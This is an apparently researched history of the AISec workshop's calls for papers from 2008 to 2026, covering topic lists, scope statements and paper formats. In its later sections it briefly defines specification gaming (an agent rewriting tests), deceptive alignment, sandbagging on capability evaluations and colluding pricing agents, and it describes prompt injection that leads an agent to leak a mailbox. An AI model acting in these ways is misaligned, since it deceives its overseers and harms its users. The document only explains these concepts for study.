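# How the AISec workshop's call for papers changed from 2008 to 2026

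## The workshop and the surviving record of its calls

AISec, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, is a one-day academic meeting on using artificial intelligence (AI) to protect computer systems and on protecting AI systems from attack. It has taken place every year since 2008 alongside the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), a leading research conference in computer security. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, sponsors both events through its Special Interest Group on Security, Audit and Control (SIGSAC). The nineteenth edition met in The Hague on 15 November 2026, according to AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026). AISEC 2026 in Trento is a separate event.

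Workshops at CCS are narrower than the conference and publish their own proceedings. The 2009 call for workshop proposals from ACM CCS asked for full-day meetings, each on one topic "at the forefront of security research". Anyone proposing a new workshop had to supply a draft call for papers stating its scope and topics. ACM CCS's *cfp CCS2010 Wkps* repeated this rule the next year. Proposers therefore wrote a workshop's first call both for the conference, which decided whether to hold the workshop, and for researchers who might submit papers.

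A call for papers is the public notice in which organisers say what research they want and under what rules. It usually begins with a scope statement, a paragraph or two on the workshop's purpose, and it contains a bulleted list of "topics of interest". It also gives the kinds of paper the organisers will take, length limits, dates, and the committee of reviewers. Under the call for the fifth workshop, AISec (2012), authors had until 16 July to submit at most ten double-column pages, not counting references and appendices. They would hear back on 13 August and present on 19 October.

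### Origin, name and size

The first call survives in Cipher's *Past Conferences and Journal Special Issues* (2008), an archive that the IEEE's technical committee on security and privacy keeps. It opens with a complaint common at the time, that the quantity of information and communication online was the cause of viruses, phishing and other security and privacy problems. The organisers answered that it also brought at least as many benefits, since recent advances in AI had often come from larger amounts of data, and machine learning could already help to detect network intrusions. They wanted the workshop to let security and AI researchers exchange ideas, because gaining those benefits required the first group to have expertise in AI and the second to understand security problems.

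A year later, the foreword to the *Proceedings of the 2nd ACM workshop on Security and artificial intelligence* (2009) stated this as a mission: "to stimulate increased collaboration between the Security and AI communities". Rubinstein (2011), in *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence*, still called it the "original mission". Progress seems to have been slow. According to the description of the *Proceedings of the 2016 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security Workshop* (2016), neither community paid much attention to the other, with security researchers usually treating AI components as black boxes and learning researchers seldom considering what their algorithms implied for security or privacy.

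The order of the words in the workshop's name changed in 2013, but the change seems to have settled an existing inconsistency and is poor evidence that the organisers had moved their attention from security to AI. The computer science bibliography dblp, in *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)*, gives the proceedings as "Security and Artificial Intelligence" up to 2012 and as "Artificial Intelligence and Security" from 2013. A library catalogue lists the first volume as *Proceedings of the 1st ACM workshop on Workshop on AISec* (2008), which uses only the abbreviation. Another library's entry for the *Proceedings of the 2016 ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2016) lists the 2010 volume with AI first. Rubinstein welcomed readers to the workshop on "Artificial Intelligence & Security" in a volume whose title had the opposite order, and the 2012 call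 also put AI first. The abbreviation AISec had put AI first from the start.

For most of its history AISec was small. The organisers accepted nine of 20 submissions in 2008, which matches the programme reproduced in dblp's *1st AISecCCS 2008* (2008), with its nine papers and two keynotes. In 2009 they accepted 10 of 24. Submissions reached 38 in 2016 and fell to 32 in 2018. The *Proceedings of the 13th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2020) records 28 for 2020. The organisers accepted between nine and twelve papers in every year with a known figure, probably because that is about as many as fit in one day of talks. The acceptance rate therefore varied with the number of submissions, from 67% in 2010 to 28% in 2018. With so few papers a year, a difference of two on a subject can look like a trend.

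The 2026 programme had 39 papers in its two poster sessions. Part of that increase comes from a change of format. Every accepted paper now gets a poster and only eight also get a ten-minute talk, so the timetable no longer limits how many papers the workshop can accept. But the workshop also seems to have grown. The 2012 call lists 20 reviewers on its programme committee, and AISec's *10th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2017) lists 29. The 2026 committee has more than 140, far more than a few dozen submissions would need.

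### Two directions of research

AI for security means using AI to protect systems. One paper at the first workshop, by Yan Zhou and W. Meador Inge, was on detecting malware by data compression. Compression programs shorten a file by exploiting patterns found in earlier data, so a compressor adapted to known malware will shorten a new malicious program more than one adapted to harmless software will. Such detectors classify a file by comparing how much each compressor shortens it.

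Security of AI means protecting the AI system itself from attack, manipulation or theft. A spam filter that keeps learning from incoming mail, for example, needs this protection because a spammer can send messages that teach it the wrong lessons, or keep rewording an advertisement until the filter lets it through. At the same 2008 workshop, Marco Barreno and seven colleagues presented *Open problems in the security of learning*. A position paper in the 2009 proceedings proposed measuring the risks to a learning system by specifying the learning model and the limits on the attacker, then computing the best attack within those limits. This line of work later became known as adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems whose inputs or training data an opponent may manipulate.

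The 2008 scope statement mentions only AI for security, describing a new field of "security and privacy solutions that leverage AI technologies". By 2013 the organisers were also describing the reverse. Their *Summary/overview for artificial intelligence and security (AISec'13)* (2013) discusses AI in adversarial settings and "conversely" the security and privacy implications of large-scale AI. In 2026 they split the day between the two, with 15 posters on AI for security and privacy in the morning and 24 on the security and privacy of AI in the afternoon.

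Some papers are hard to place in this scheme. The 2026 prize for AI for security went to Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese for a defence against attackers who use a large language model (LLM, an AI model trained on very large amounts of text) to break into systems. The defence hides instructions in material that the attacker's LLM will read, so as to change what the LLM does. This technique, called prompt injection, is ordinarily used to attack AI. The organisers evidently classified the paper by its purpose, which is to protect a system against intruders, rather than by its technique.

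### What survives of the calls

Full topic lists survive for nine of the nineteen editions. For the other years there is a short notice, a scope statement, or no text of the call. The table shows this record alongside the number of papers; a dash means no figure is available.

| Year | Surviving text of the call | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Full topic list | 20 | 9 |
| 2009 | Short notice | 24 | 10 |
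| 2010 | None found | 15 | 10 |
| 2011 | Full topic list | 18 | 10 |
| 2012 | Full topic list | 24 | 10 |
| 2013 | None found | 17 | 10 |
| 2014 | Full topic list | 24 | 12 |
| 2015 | Scope statement | 25 | 11 |
| 2016 | Full topic list | 38 | 12 |
| 2017 | Full topic list | 36 | 11 |
| 2018 | None found | 32 | 9 |
| 2019 | Short notice | – | – |
| 2020 | None found | 28 | 11 |
| 2021–2023 | None found | – | – |
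| 2024–2025 | Full topic list | – | – |
| 2026 | Full topic list | – | 39 |

Kruegel's *Call For Papers* (2009), a joint announcement of all that year's CCS workshops, includes a short AISec notice that names a handful of areas and ends "and others". ACM SIGSAC's conference page *Post-Conference Workshops* (2015) has a scope statement for that year's workshop. CONCORDIA's notice, *ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) 2019* (2019), gives no topics and only directs readers elsewhere. G5 Cyber Security's *AISec2013 Call For Papers* confirms that the organisers issued a call for 2013 but does not reproduce it.

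These gaps limit how precisely anyone can date a change. "Adversarial learning" is absent from the list that Cipher posted in March 2008, and it comes first in the list in Cipher's *Past Conferences and Journal Special Issues* (2011), posted that May. The organisers added it at some point between the two, and the 2009 notice is too brief to narrow the interval. The interval also does not show when the field became interested in the topic. RAID, a symposium on intrusion detection, already listed "Adversarial machine learning for security" among its topics in February 2010, according to Cipher's *past conferences 2010* (2010). The longest gap runs from 2018 to 2023, so a topic that is missing in 2017 and present in 2024 could have been added in any of seven years.

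### How to read a topic list

The organisers list the topics they would like to receive months before they see any papers. Cipher posted the first call almost eight months before the workshop. The list is therefore evidence of what the organisers expected, and they may be wrong about what authors will send.

A topic list also excludes nothing. The 2008 list opens with the words "include but are not limited to", as does the 2026 list, apart from a pair of brackets. The first workshop shows that the organisers meant this. None of the 15 topics in 2008 concerned attacks on learning systems, yet the reviewers accepted the paper by Barreno and colleagues on that subject. A topic's absence from a list therefore does not show that the organisers were against it or that nobody was working on it.

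The presence of a topic can mean just as little, because organisers copy from earlier calls. All 15 topics of the 2011 list reappear in 2012, with three additions. The short notice of 2009 mentions an exchange of ideas "between these AI and Security", a slip that looks like a leftover from the first call's "between these two communities". Three years later the slip was still on the conference's website, in ACM SIGSAC's *Post-Conference Workshops (October 19, 2012)* (2012), although the workshop had by then issued a fuller call with different wording.

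Five topics have kept the same wording from 2008 to 2026. One is the "design and analysis of CAPTCHAs", the tests that websites use to keep automated programs out, which are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In 2009 the workshop accepted a paper arguing that the CAPTCHA in its existing form might be near the end of its useful life. The topic may have stayed on the list since then because interest lasted or because nobody removed it, and the list alone is not enough to tell which.

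Topic lists also tend to grow. There were 15 topics in 2008 and 18 in 2012. AISec's *7th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2014) has 23, the 2017 call has 26 and the 2026 call has 35. Adding a line has no downside for the organisers and might attract a paper, while deleting one might put an author off. The number of lines on a subject is therefore a crude measure of its importance.

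Edits are more informative. Someone has to decide to add or reword a topic, which shows at least that the organisers had it in mind. Deletions are harder to interpret, since a topic may have been merged with a related one. Spam and phishing had separate lines in 2008 but share one in 2026, which adds "response" to detection and prevention, so the call still covers both topics and, if anything, covers them more broadly.

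Even a deliberate edit to the call is made by very few people. Blaine Nelson and Benjamin Rubinstein, two of the three programme co-chairs in 2012, co-wrote the 2008 paper on the security of learning, and Rubinstein was also one of the four editors of the 2011 proceedings. "Adversarial Learning" was first on the list of topics in both 2011 and 2012. Its position may reflect the chairs' own research as much as any wider shift in the field. Other people's submissions are better evidence of such a shift, but the sample is small because the workshop accepted only about ten papers in a typical year.

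## The calls from 2008 to 2022: security applications, adversarial learning, privacy and deep learning

The 2008 call listed spam and CAPTCHAs but not adversarial learning. By 2012 the organisers were listing spam detection, CAPTCHAs, adversarial learning and privacy-preserving data mining together, and over the next five years they added new subjects and removed almost nothing. A common account has AISec starting with spam and CAPTCHAs and turning to adversarial learning and privacy later, but the surviving calls support this only for the first few years.

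### The short notice and the 2012 list

In the 2009 notice that Kruegel circulated, the organisers asked for ways to use AI to detect spam, botnets and insider threats, identify malware, deal with phishing, and study incentives in systems meant to protect security or privacy. A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that one attacker controls remotely, and an insider threat comes from someone who misuses legitimate access. Research on incentives examines whether the people who run or use a system gain anything by keeping it secure. AI is a tool in all the named areas, and none of them is about attacks on AI.

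This wording kept circulating long after it was out of date. InfoSec News (2011), in *Pre-Conference and Post-Conference Workshops*, forwarded it on 2 May 2011, the same month that Cipher posted a full AISec list. The conference's own page still had it in 2012. ACM SIGSAC last edited that page on 14 May, eleven days after Zannone (2012), in *AISec 2012*, sent the full call to a mailing list. The workshop's own calls are better evidence here, because a reader with only the conference's notices would conclude that the workshop's interests had not changed in three years.

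AISec's 2012 list has 18 topics and no headings. The two entries after adversarial learning, robust statistics and online learning, are closely related to it. Robust statistics covers methods whose results a few false data points cannot change much. For example, one very large number barely shifts the median of a set but can move the mean a long way. An attacker who slips false examples into training data is trying to exploit this kind of sensitivity. Online learning means updating a model with each new example instead of training it once on a fixed set, as a spam filter does when it keeps learning from incoming mail.

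Most of the other entries concern AI as a security tool. "Vulnerability testing through intelligent probing", for instance, includes fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of unexpected inputs to find the ones that make it fail. Another entry covers generating training and test sets, which are hard to get because companies seldom share records of attacks on them. Adaptive side-channel attacks are harder to classify. The attacker infers a secret from signals such as a device's timing or power use, and chooses each measurement based on the earlier ones. Privacy-preserving data mining means finding patterns across many people's records without exposing any individual record.

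The 2012 list includes neither insider threats nor incentives. One possible reason is that different CCS workshops cover different subjects. By 2015 insider threats had a separate workshop at the conference, according to ACM SIGSAC's programme. Privacy had one much earlier, the Workshop on Privacy in the Electronic Society, which held its tenth meeting in 2011. Researchers could therefore send a privacy paper to another workshop at the same conference, so the small number of privacy topics in AISec's early calls is weak evidence of how much the field cared about privacy.

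Other events had already paired privacy with adversarial learning. Cipher's *Calls for Papers* (2011) includes the notice for PSDML, a workshop on privacy and security in data mining held in Barcelona in September 2010. Its organisers wrote that privacy concerns had led to privacy-preserving data mining, and that applications such as intrusion detection had led to adversarial learning algorithms. They described both as active areas of research in the last few years. The PSDML page was on the website of Christos Dimitrakakis, who reviewed papers for AISec in 2012 and co-wrote its 2013 overview. GameSec, a new conference on game theory and security, also listed adversarial machine learning in March 2010. Cipher's archive has calls for three other workshops at CCS that year but none for AISec, so we don't know whether AISec's organisers had added the topic by then.

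The common account is therefore right about which topics were on the first list, but adversarial learning followed within little more than three years. The 2008 scope statement already covered privacy, although only as something AI could help protect, so privacy was not a separate stage that came after adversarial learning.

### Three headings in 2014

In its 2014 call, AISec kept all 18 topics, added five and grouped the 23 under three headings: "Theoretical topics related to security" (five topics), "Security applications" (eight) and "Security-related AI problems" (ten). The 2013 call does not survive, so it is unclear whether the organisers introduced the headings that year or in 2014.

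These headings do not separate AI for security from the security of AI. Adversarial learning, the topic most clearly about attacks on AI, is under theory rather than the third heading, which includes fuzzing, access control and the detection of anomalous behaviour, all uses of AI to protect something else. The organisers also split privacy, putting differential privacy under theory and the other privacy entries under AI problems. Counting the entries under each heading is therefore a poor way to measure the balance between AI for security and the security of AI.

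Two of the five additions strengthened privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data. Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and that M is a procedure which computes a result with some randomness added. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

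Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped. With ε = 0.1, including or leaving out one person can make any result at most about 1.105 times as likely. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that person's record was in the data. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but usually requires more noise, which makes the result less accurate.

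Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other. For example, three banks could use it to find their total losses from fraud. Each bank splits its own figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the other banks. Each bank then announces the sum of the three numbers it holds. The three sums add up to the total losses, and no bank has seen another's figure.

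Secure multiparty computation hides each party's inputs during the computation, but it does not limit what the answer reveals. If only two banks took part, each could subtract its own losses from the total and learn the other's. Differential privacy limits what the answer reveals, but it does not by itself stop whoever runs the computation from seeing the raw data. A system may therefore need both. Both topics are more specific than the older entry on privacy-preserving data mining, which remained on the list.

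The other three additions were learning in stochastic games, authorship identification and distributed inference for security. A stochastic game models two or more players who move repeatedly in a situation that changes partly by chance and partly through their moves. It suits contests like the one between a spammer and a filter, where each side adjusts to the other. Authorship identification means using a text's style to work out who wrote it. Distributed inference means drawing conclusions from information held in several places, such as sensors in different parts of a network.

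### What changed in 2016 and 2017

Full lists survive for both 2016 and 2017, so the second set of changes happened between those two calls. The additions that first appear in the 2016 list may have been made in 2015, for which there is only a scope statement.

| Call | Topics | Added since the previous full list | Missing since the previous full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 23 | Learning in stochastic games; differential privacy; authorship identification; distributed inference; secure multiparty computation | None |
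| 2016 | 28 | Economics of security; high-throughput abuse detection; large-scale active learning; defence against multiple attack vectors; well-resourced adversaries | None |
| 2017 | 26 | Data anonymization and de-anonymization; security in social networks; user authentication | Authorship identification; four of the five entries on massive scale |

Four of the 2016 additions belonged to a special topic, "Machine learning and security at massive scale". In the call, ACM (2016) pointed to companies such as Google, Amazon and Splunk, which were using learning technologies on their customers' data. At that scale, a detection system has to process huge numbers of events quickly, and people can label only a tiny fraction of them. Active learning helps with the shortage of labels by having the model select the most useful examples for a person to label.

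The special topic lasted one year. In 2017 the organisers moved its fifth entry, big data analytics, back to the security applications, where it had been in 2014, and removed the other four. These removals are weak evidence of declining interest, because a special topic is usually meant to be temporary. They also explain why the list shrank even though the organisers added three new subjects that year.

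Two of the topics added in ACM's *AISec 2017* (2017), de-anonymization and authentication, had precedents in earlier calls. De-anonymization means linking records back to people after someone has removed the names, often by matching the records with a second dataset. Authorship identification, an older entry, does something similar for anonymous texts, so the organisers may have folded it into the broader topic. They had mentioned authentication since at least 2012 as one purpose of detecting anomalous behaviour, and in 2017 they kept that mention and added a separate line for it. Security in social networks, also added in 2017, has no such predecessor on the surviving lists. One of the four organisers that year, David Freeman, worked at LinkedIn, which may have influenced the addition.

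By 2016 the call had added economics of security, which also resembles the "incentives in security/privacy systems" in the 2009 notice. The organisers seem to have brought back an earlier interest and worded it more generally.

All 18 topics from 2012 were still on the list in 2017, and 13 of them are in AISec's 2026 call in some wording. Fairness is not on any of the lists from 2012 to 2017, or on the 2026 list. In their welcome to the 2019 workshop, Afroz, Biggio and colleagues (2019) still named the older applications of malware, spam and intrusion detection, alongside privacy-preserving learning and learning against adversaries.

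### Paper types and anonymity

In 2012 the organisers also added systematization-of-knowledge papers, which organise and assess earlier research, to the original research, position papers and open-problem papers they already accepted. They wanted the new papers to draw out the AI contributions of a previously published series of security papers. This suggests they thought enough work had accumulated to need organising.

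In 2014 the workshop began accepting presentation-only papers as an experiment. Authors could present research that was under review elsewhere or had come out that year. These papers received only a light review and did not appear in the proceedings, and original submissions had priority. The organisers kept the category in 2015 and 2017. In 2017 they also introduced five-minute "lightning" talks on work in progress, for which applicants needed to submit only 200 words. The committee could also offer a lightning talk when it rejected an interesting paper. Both formats let people bring recent or unfinished work to a meeting that published only about ten papers a year. The published papers therefore cover only part of the work participants could hear about in those years.

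Authors did not have to anonymize their submissions in 2012 or 2014, but they did in 2017. The surviving texts for 2015 and 2016 do not show when the rule changed.

### From big data to attackers

The scope statements changed more than the topic lists did. In 2012 the organisers wrote about the growth of big data and about security information and event management systems, which collect logs and alerts from across an organisation in one place. They expected cloud computing to make large-scale machine learning available for detecting abuse. Every example in that statement is of AI improving security, but the topic list below it begins with adversarial learning. The organisers had therefore listed attacks on learning systems as a topic before they mentioned them in the workshop's description.

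By 2014, the organisers had updated the description to say that AI was part of critical infrastructure, including electrical grids and healthcare, and that adversaries might try to "mislead or evade intelligent machines", as spammers do with filters.

The calls also began to treat AI as a source of privacy problems. In 2008 the organisers hoped for privacy solutions that used AI. In 2014 they wrote that data mining and machine learning were creating "a wealth of privacy issues", because so much data was available and accessible. This is a larger change than the addition of two privacy topics to the list. The organisers' overview of the 2013 workshop had already mentioned the privacy implications of large-scale AI, so the idea was probably at least a year older than the surviving call.

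In their 2016 statement, the organisers wrote that researchers working between the security and machine learning communities had created "a new branch of research known as secure learning". The term had already appeared among the keywords of *Summary/overview for artificial intelligence and security (AISec'13)*. The organisers treated learning technologies both as possible solutions and as possible vulnerabilities, which needed protection so that they would not misbehave or leak information to an adversary. Of the scope statements up to 2017, this one treats these two roles most equally.

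However, organisers have reasons to describe their subject as a growing field. The AISec organisers were partly advertising the workshop when they called it the "sole long-running venue" for the subject in the same text. They also dropped the term "secure learning" from the scope statement in 2017, when they went back to much of the 2014 wording, including the sentence about adversaries who mislead or evade machines. Adversarial learning remained first on the list, so dropping the term did not mean they had lost interest in the subject.

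### Deep learning and model confidentiality

The 2017 call does not mention deep learning in its scope statement or its 26 topics. The earliest surviving AISec text that does is a notice on a security news site, Help Net Security's *ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISEC) 2019* (2019). In a new sentence, the organisers wrote that many people had recently taken up deep learning and that its security was "difficult to reason about directly", which made the research more important. *AISec'20* (2020) has the same sentence. Since the 2018 call does not survive, the organisers could have first written the sentence for 2018 or 2019.

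The difficulty they had in mind comes from how a deep learning system works. It is a neural network with many layers, and its behaviour depends on a very large number of values set during training. An analyst can inspect a simple spam filter that gives each word a weight and see which words a spammer should add or avoid, but can't interpret a deep network as easily. Researchers therefore learn about many of its weaknesses by attacking it, and a failed attack does not prove that a better one would fail too.

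Deep learning was already in wide use by 2017, so the calls were late to name it. Authors could still submit work on attacks against deep networks under adversarial learning, which covers attacks on any learning system, so the late mention does not mean that the organisers were turning such work away.

The 2024 list includes "security of deep learning systems" directly after adversarial learning (ACM, 2024), so the organisers added the topic between 2018 and 2024. They may have done so in 2018 or 2019, when they added the sentence to the scope statement, but this is uncertain because the list and the scope statement changed in different years for adversarial learning.

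*AISSAI22* (2022), the call for a June 2022 workshop in Rome on AI for security and security for AI, is outside the AISec series but also includes the phrase "Security of deep learning systems". Six other lines in it match AISec's 2017 list word for word, among them "Security in social networks" and "Intrusion detection and response". The brackets in "include (but are not limited to)" match AISec's 2024 call and not the 2017 one. The organisers in Rome probably worked from an AISec call issued after 2017, which would mean AISec had added the deep learning topic by the middle of 2022. This is an inference from shared wording, and AISec could have borrowed from the Rome call instead.

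"Model confidentiality" is harder to date. It covers ways to stop others from copying a trained model or extracting what it has learned. An attacker who can only send questions to a model may record its answers and train a copy on them. Differential privacy, one of the older privacy topics, protects the people whose records are in the data. Model confidentiality also protects the owner who paid for the training.

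The 2016 scope statement mentioned a related problem, learning technologies that leak information, but the organisers did not list this topic separately in 2016 or 2017. The 2024 call lists it under security-related AI problems. Neither the scope texts of 2019 and 2020 nor the list from Rome includes it, so its first listing can still be dated only to the period from 2018 to 2024.

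## The calls from 2023 to 2026: generative AI, agents and AI safety

The topic lists of 2017 and 2024 differ by only five entries, though the organisers may have added and then removed others in between. They added the security of deep learning systems, model confidentiality and two entries on misuse and generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code), and removed online learning. In 2025 they added one entry and removed one. In 2026 they made the largest revision in the surviving record, rewriting the scope statement, removing eight entries and adding 15, ten of them under a new heading on AI safety.

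The table leaves out entries that the organisers only reworded or merged.

| Call | Topics | Added since the previous full list | Missing since the previous full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | Security of deep learning systems; model confidentiality; AI misuse; safety and ethical issues of generative AI | Online learning |
| 2025 | 29 | Securing AI agents | Generating training and test sets |
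| 2026 | 35 | Ten entries on AI safety and trustworthiness; security and privacy on the web; cyber-threat intelligence; data markets; safe and usable applications of AI; human factors | Learning in games; botnet detection; security in social networks; big data analytics; user authentication; securing AI agents; anomalous behaviour detection; safety and ethical issues of generative AI |

### Misuse and generative AI in 2024

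The 2024 call on the ACM workshop's website lists "AI Misuse", with automated hacking by LLMs, misinformation and deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings that imitate real people) as examples. In these cases the AI usually works as its user intends, and the user is the attacker. Misuse therefore does not fit either of the workshop's older directions very well, since the aim is to protect other people from what someone does with AI. A defence might detect fake recordings or train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking.

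The last entry on the 2024 list, "Safety and ethical issues of Generative AI", is broad enough to include harm that nobody intended.

Neither entry is on the 2017 list. AISec's *16th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2023) lists that year's keynotes and accepted papers but does not include its call, so the organisers could have added the entries in any year from 2018 to 2024. 2023 or 2024 seems much more likely than an earlier year, because LLMs came into wide use only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mario Fritz discussed misinformation, deepfakes and the security of LLMs in a keynote at the 2023 workshop, but this does not show whether these subjects were in the call, which the organisers had issued months before.

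The organisers changed their description of the workshop more slowly than the list of topics. The 2024 scope statement still includes the 2019 sentence about deep learning and does not mention generative AI. In the welcome to the proceedings, ACM's *AISec '24* (2024), the organisers gave much the same examples of the field's topics as their predecessors had in 2019. They also called the meeting the 16th workshop when it was the 17th, which suggests that they reused the previous year's text.

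### Agents in 2025

The organisers added "Securing AI agents" to the call for AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025). An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as reading a user's email, searching the web or running programs.

Agents make prompt injection more dangerous. If an attacker hides instructions in an email, a chatbot may summarise the email misleadingly, but an agent with access to the whole mailbox might forward private messages to the attacker. The organisers put the new entry under "Security applications", although it is about protecting AI.

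They also removed the entry on generating training and test sets, which had been on every surviving full list since 2012. They changed nothing else on the list and kept the 2024 scope statement word for word.

### The rewritten scope statement of 2026

In 2024 and 2025 the organisers described "a dramatic increase" in applications of AI to security and privacy. In 2026 they called them "ubiquitous". They also stopped describing the adoption of deep learning as recent and named LLMs as an example of it.

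They changed their account of privacy more. In 2014, 2024 and 2025 they had attributed privacy problems to the abundance and accessibility of data. In 2026 they named two specific problems, the extraction of sensitive data from trained models and the use of sensitive or confidential data for training. Extraction is possible because a language model can memorise rare passages from its training data. An attacker who supplies the start of such a passage can sometimes get the model to complete it, perhaps with someone's phone number. Deleting the original document afterwards does not remove the passage from the model. Training on confidential data can be a problem even if nothing leaks, since the people concerned may not have agreed to it. The 2016 call had already mentioned leaks.

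The new scope statement doesn't include AI safety or agents, although ten of the 35 listed topics are about safety. In 2012, the call's description was also less up to date than its list of topics.

They also made the older entries more general. "Security of deep learning systems" became "Security of AI/ML-systems" (ML is machine learning), and two of the three old headings now mention privacy as well as security. Two new entries, on human factors and on "Safe and Usable applications of AI", concern the people who use these systems. Another is on extracting cyber-threat intelligence, which is useful information about attackers and their methods, from sources such as incident reports. Of the other two, one is on the web and one is on markets where companies buy and sell data.

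The call gives no reasons for any of this, so anyone reading only the call can only guess at the organisers' motives. The organisers also published an Executive Summary, which explains, among other things, how they honoured individual reviewers, and slides with "behind the curtains" details about the workshop.

### The entries on AI safety

The organisers named their new heading "AI Safety and Trustworthiness". Security researchers usually assume an attacker, but AI safety research also covers systems that do harm without one, for instance because they have learned the wrong goal.

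Its first entry is on failures of alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. One such failure is specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal measure of success but defeats its purpose. For example, a coding agent that earns a reward whenever a program passes its tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training and testing but has other aims that it would act on later, would be harder to notice. The organisers paired deceptive alignment with sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

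Sandbagging matters most for dangerous capability evaluations, another new entry. These test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for instance by finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. A model that sandbagged would look safer than it is. The entry on red-teaming covers attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. The organisers want this done to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. A single weakness in such a model may affect many products.

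Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check, often with help from other AI systems. For example, one model might point out likely errors in a long program so that a person has to examine only those parts. The same entry includes human-in-the-loop supervision, in which a person reviews or approves a system's decisions before they take effect.

Two entries are about agents. Multi-agent coordination risks arise when several agents interact. For example, agents that set prices for competing shops might settle on high prices without being told to collude. Containment limits what an agent can reach, perhaps by running it on a computer without an internet connection. Guardrails check an agent's inputs or actions and block those that break a rule.

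Truthfulness, calibration and hallucination share an entry. A truthful model avoids making false statements, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The last two entries are AI ethics, which concerns how people ought to build and use AI, and the risks to society from misuse and proliferation. Proliferation is the spread of powerful AI to more people who could abuse it.

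Seven of the ten entries have no predecessor on the 2025 list. The entry on risks to society extends "AI Misuse", which the organisers also kept in its old place. "AI Ethics" takes over part of the line on generative AI. The entry on containment and guardrails is the nearest successor to "Securing AI agents". Securing an agent mainly means protecting it from attackers, whereas containment limits the harm it can do to others. The two overlap because, for example, blocking an agent from sending email also stops a prompt injection from making it leak a mailbox that way.

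Much of this is close to what security researchers already did. They have long tested systems by attacking them and run untrusted programs in isolation, and a deceptively aligned model would be a kind of adversary. Calibration is further from their usual work, since a badly calibrated answer may be just a mistake rather than the result of an attack. The organisers divided all the 2026 papers between AI for security and the security of AI and held no separate session on safety, so they probably saw safety as an extension of the workshop's subject rather than a third branch.

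Another workshop, AI Security and Privacy, uses "AI safety" differently in its 2026 call, where the term covers safe system architectures, standards and certification, and safety education. These topics are closer to the engineering of safe products, whereas most of AISec's entries come from research on alignment and on the risks of very capable models. The AI Security and Privacy call also includes the line "Safety and ethical issues of Generative AI", which AISec dropped from its own call that year.

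The call for a *Multi-Agent Security Workshop* at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, already included misalignment and coordination between AI systems in 2023, so AISec was not especially early in listing these subjects. But AISec accepted related work before its call had a heading for it, including, in 2023, a paper on safety in reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system through rewards.

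### What the organisers removed, and what remains from 2012

Some of the topics removed in 2026 seem to be covered by other entries. Work on botnets can go under malware or network intrusion, and work on anomalous behaviour often fits under intrusion detection. Social networks are part of the web, which has a new entry. User authentication and learning in games have no equally obvious place, although a paper on a game between an attacker and a learning system could still count as adversarial machine learning.

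Researchers also kept working on botnets, authentication and fraud after these subjects disappeared from the call, so the removals are poor evidence that interest in them had ended. In 2024 the workshop accepted a paper on detecting botnets from the certificates they use for encrypted connections. In 2025 it accepted one on recognising suspicious logins and another on detecting fraud in transactions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform.

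The table matches each of the 18 topics in AISec's *5th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2012) with the closest entry in the 2026 call to show how much of the early list remains. It ignores differences in capitalization.

| Topic in 2012 | Entry in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial learning | Adversarial ML | Reworded |
| Robust statistics | Robust statistics | None |
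| Online learning | – | Removed by 2024 |
| Computer forensics | Computer forensics | None |
| Spam detection | Spam and phishing detection, prevention, and response | Merged |
| Botnet detection | – | Removed in 2026 |
| Intrusion detection | (Network) intrusion detection and response | Reworded |
| Malware identification | Malware identification and analysis | Reworded |
| Big data analytics for security | – | Removed in 2026 |
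| Adaptive side-channel attacks | Adaptive side-channel attacks | None |
| Privacy-preserving data mining | Privacy-preserving data mining | None |
| Design and analysis of CAPTCHAs | Design and analysis of CAPTCHAs | None |
| Phishing detection and prevention | Spam and phishing detection, prevention, and response | Merged |
| AI approaches to trust and reputation | AI approaches to trust and reputation | None |
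| Vulnerability testing through intelligent probing | Vulnerability testing through intelligent probing | None |
| Content-driven security policy management and access control | Content-driven security policy management and access control | None |
| Generating training and test sets | – | Removed in 2025 |
| Anomalous behaviour detection | – | Removed in 2026 |

Thirteen of the 18 topics in the 2012 call remain in the 2026 call, eight of them with the same wording. They take up 12 entries, because spam and phishing now share one. The organisers added so many other topics that these 12 entries make up only about a third of the 2026 list.

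CAPTCHAs stayed on the list in 2026. The organisers removed eight entries and reworded several others that year, so they probably kept CAPTCHAs on purpose, which is a little less clear for earlier years.

### Fairness and ethics

The word "fairness" appears in none of the surviving full lists. In machine learning, fairness usually concerns whether a system treats different groups of people equally well. It can matter for security too. For example, a voice-controlled system designed to reject attackers' audio might wrongly reject people with one accent more often than others.

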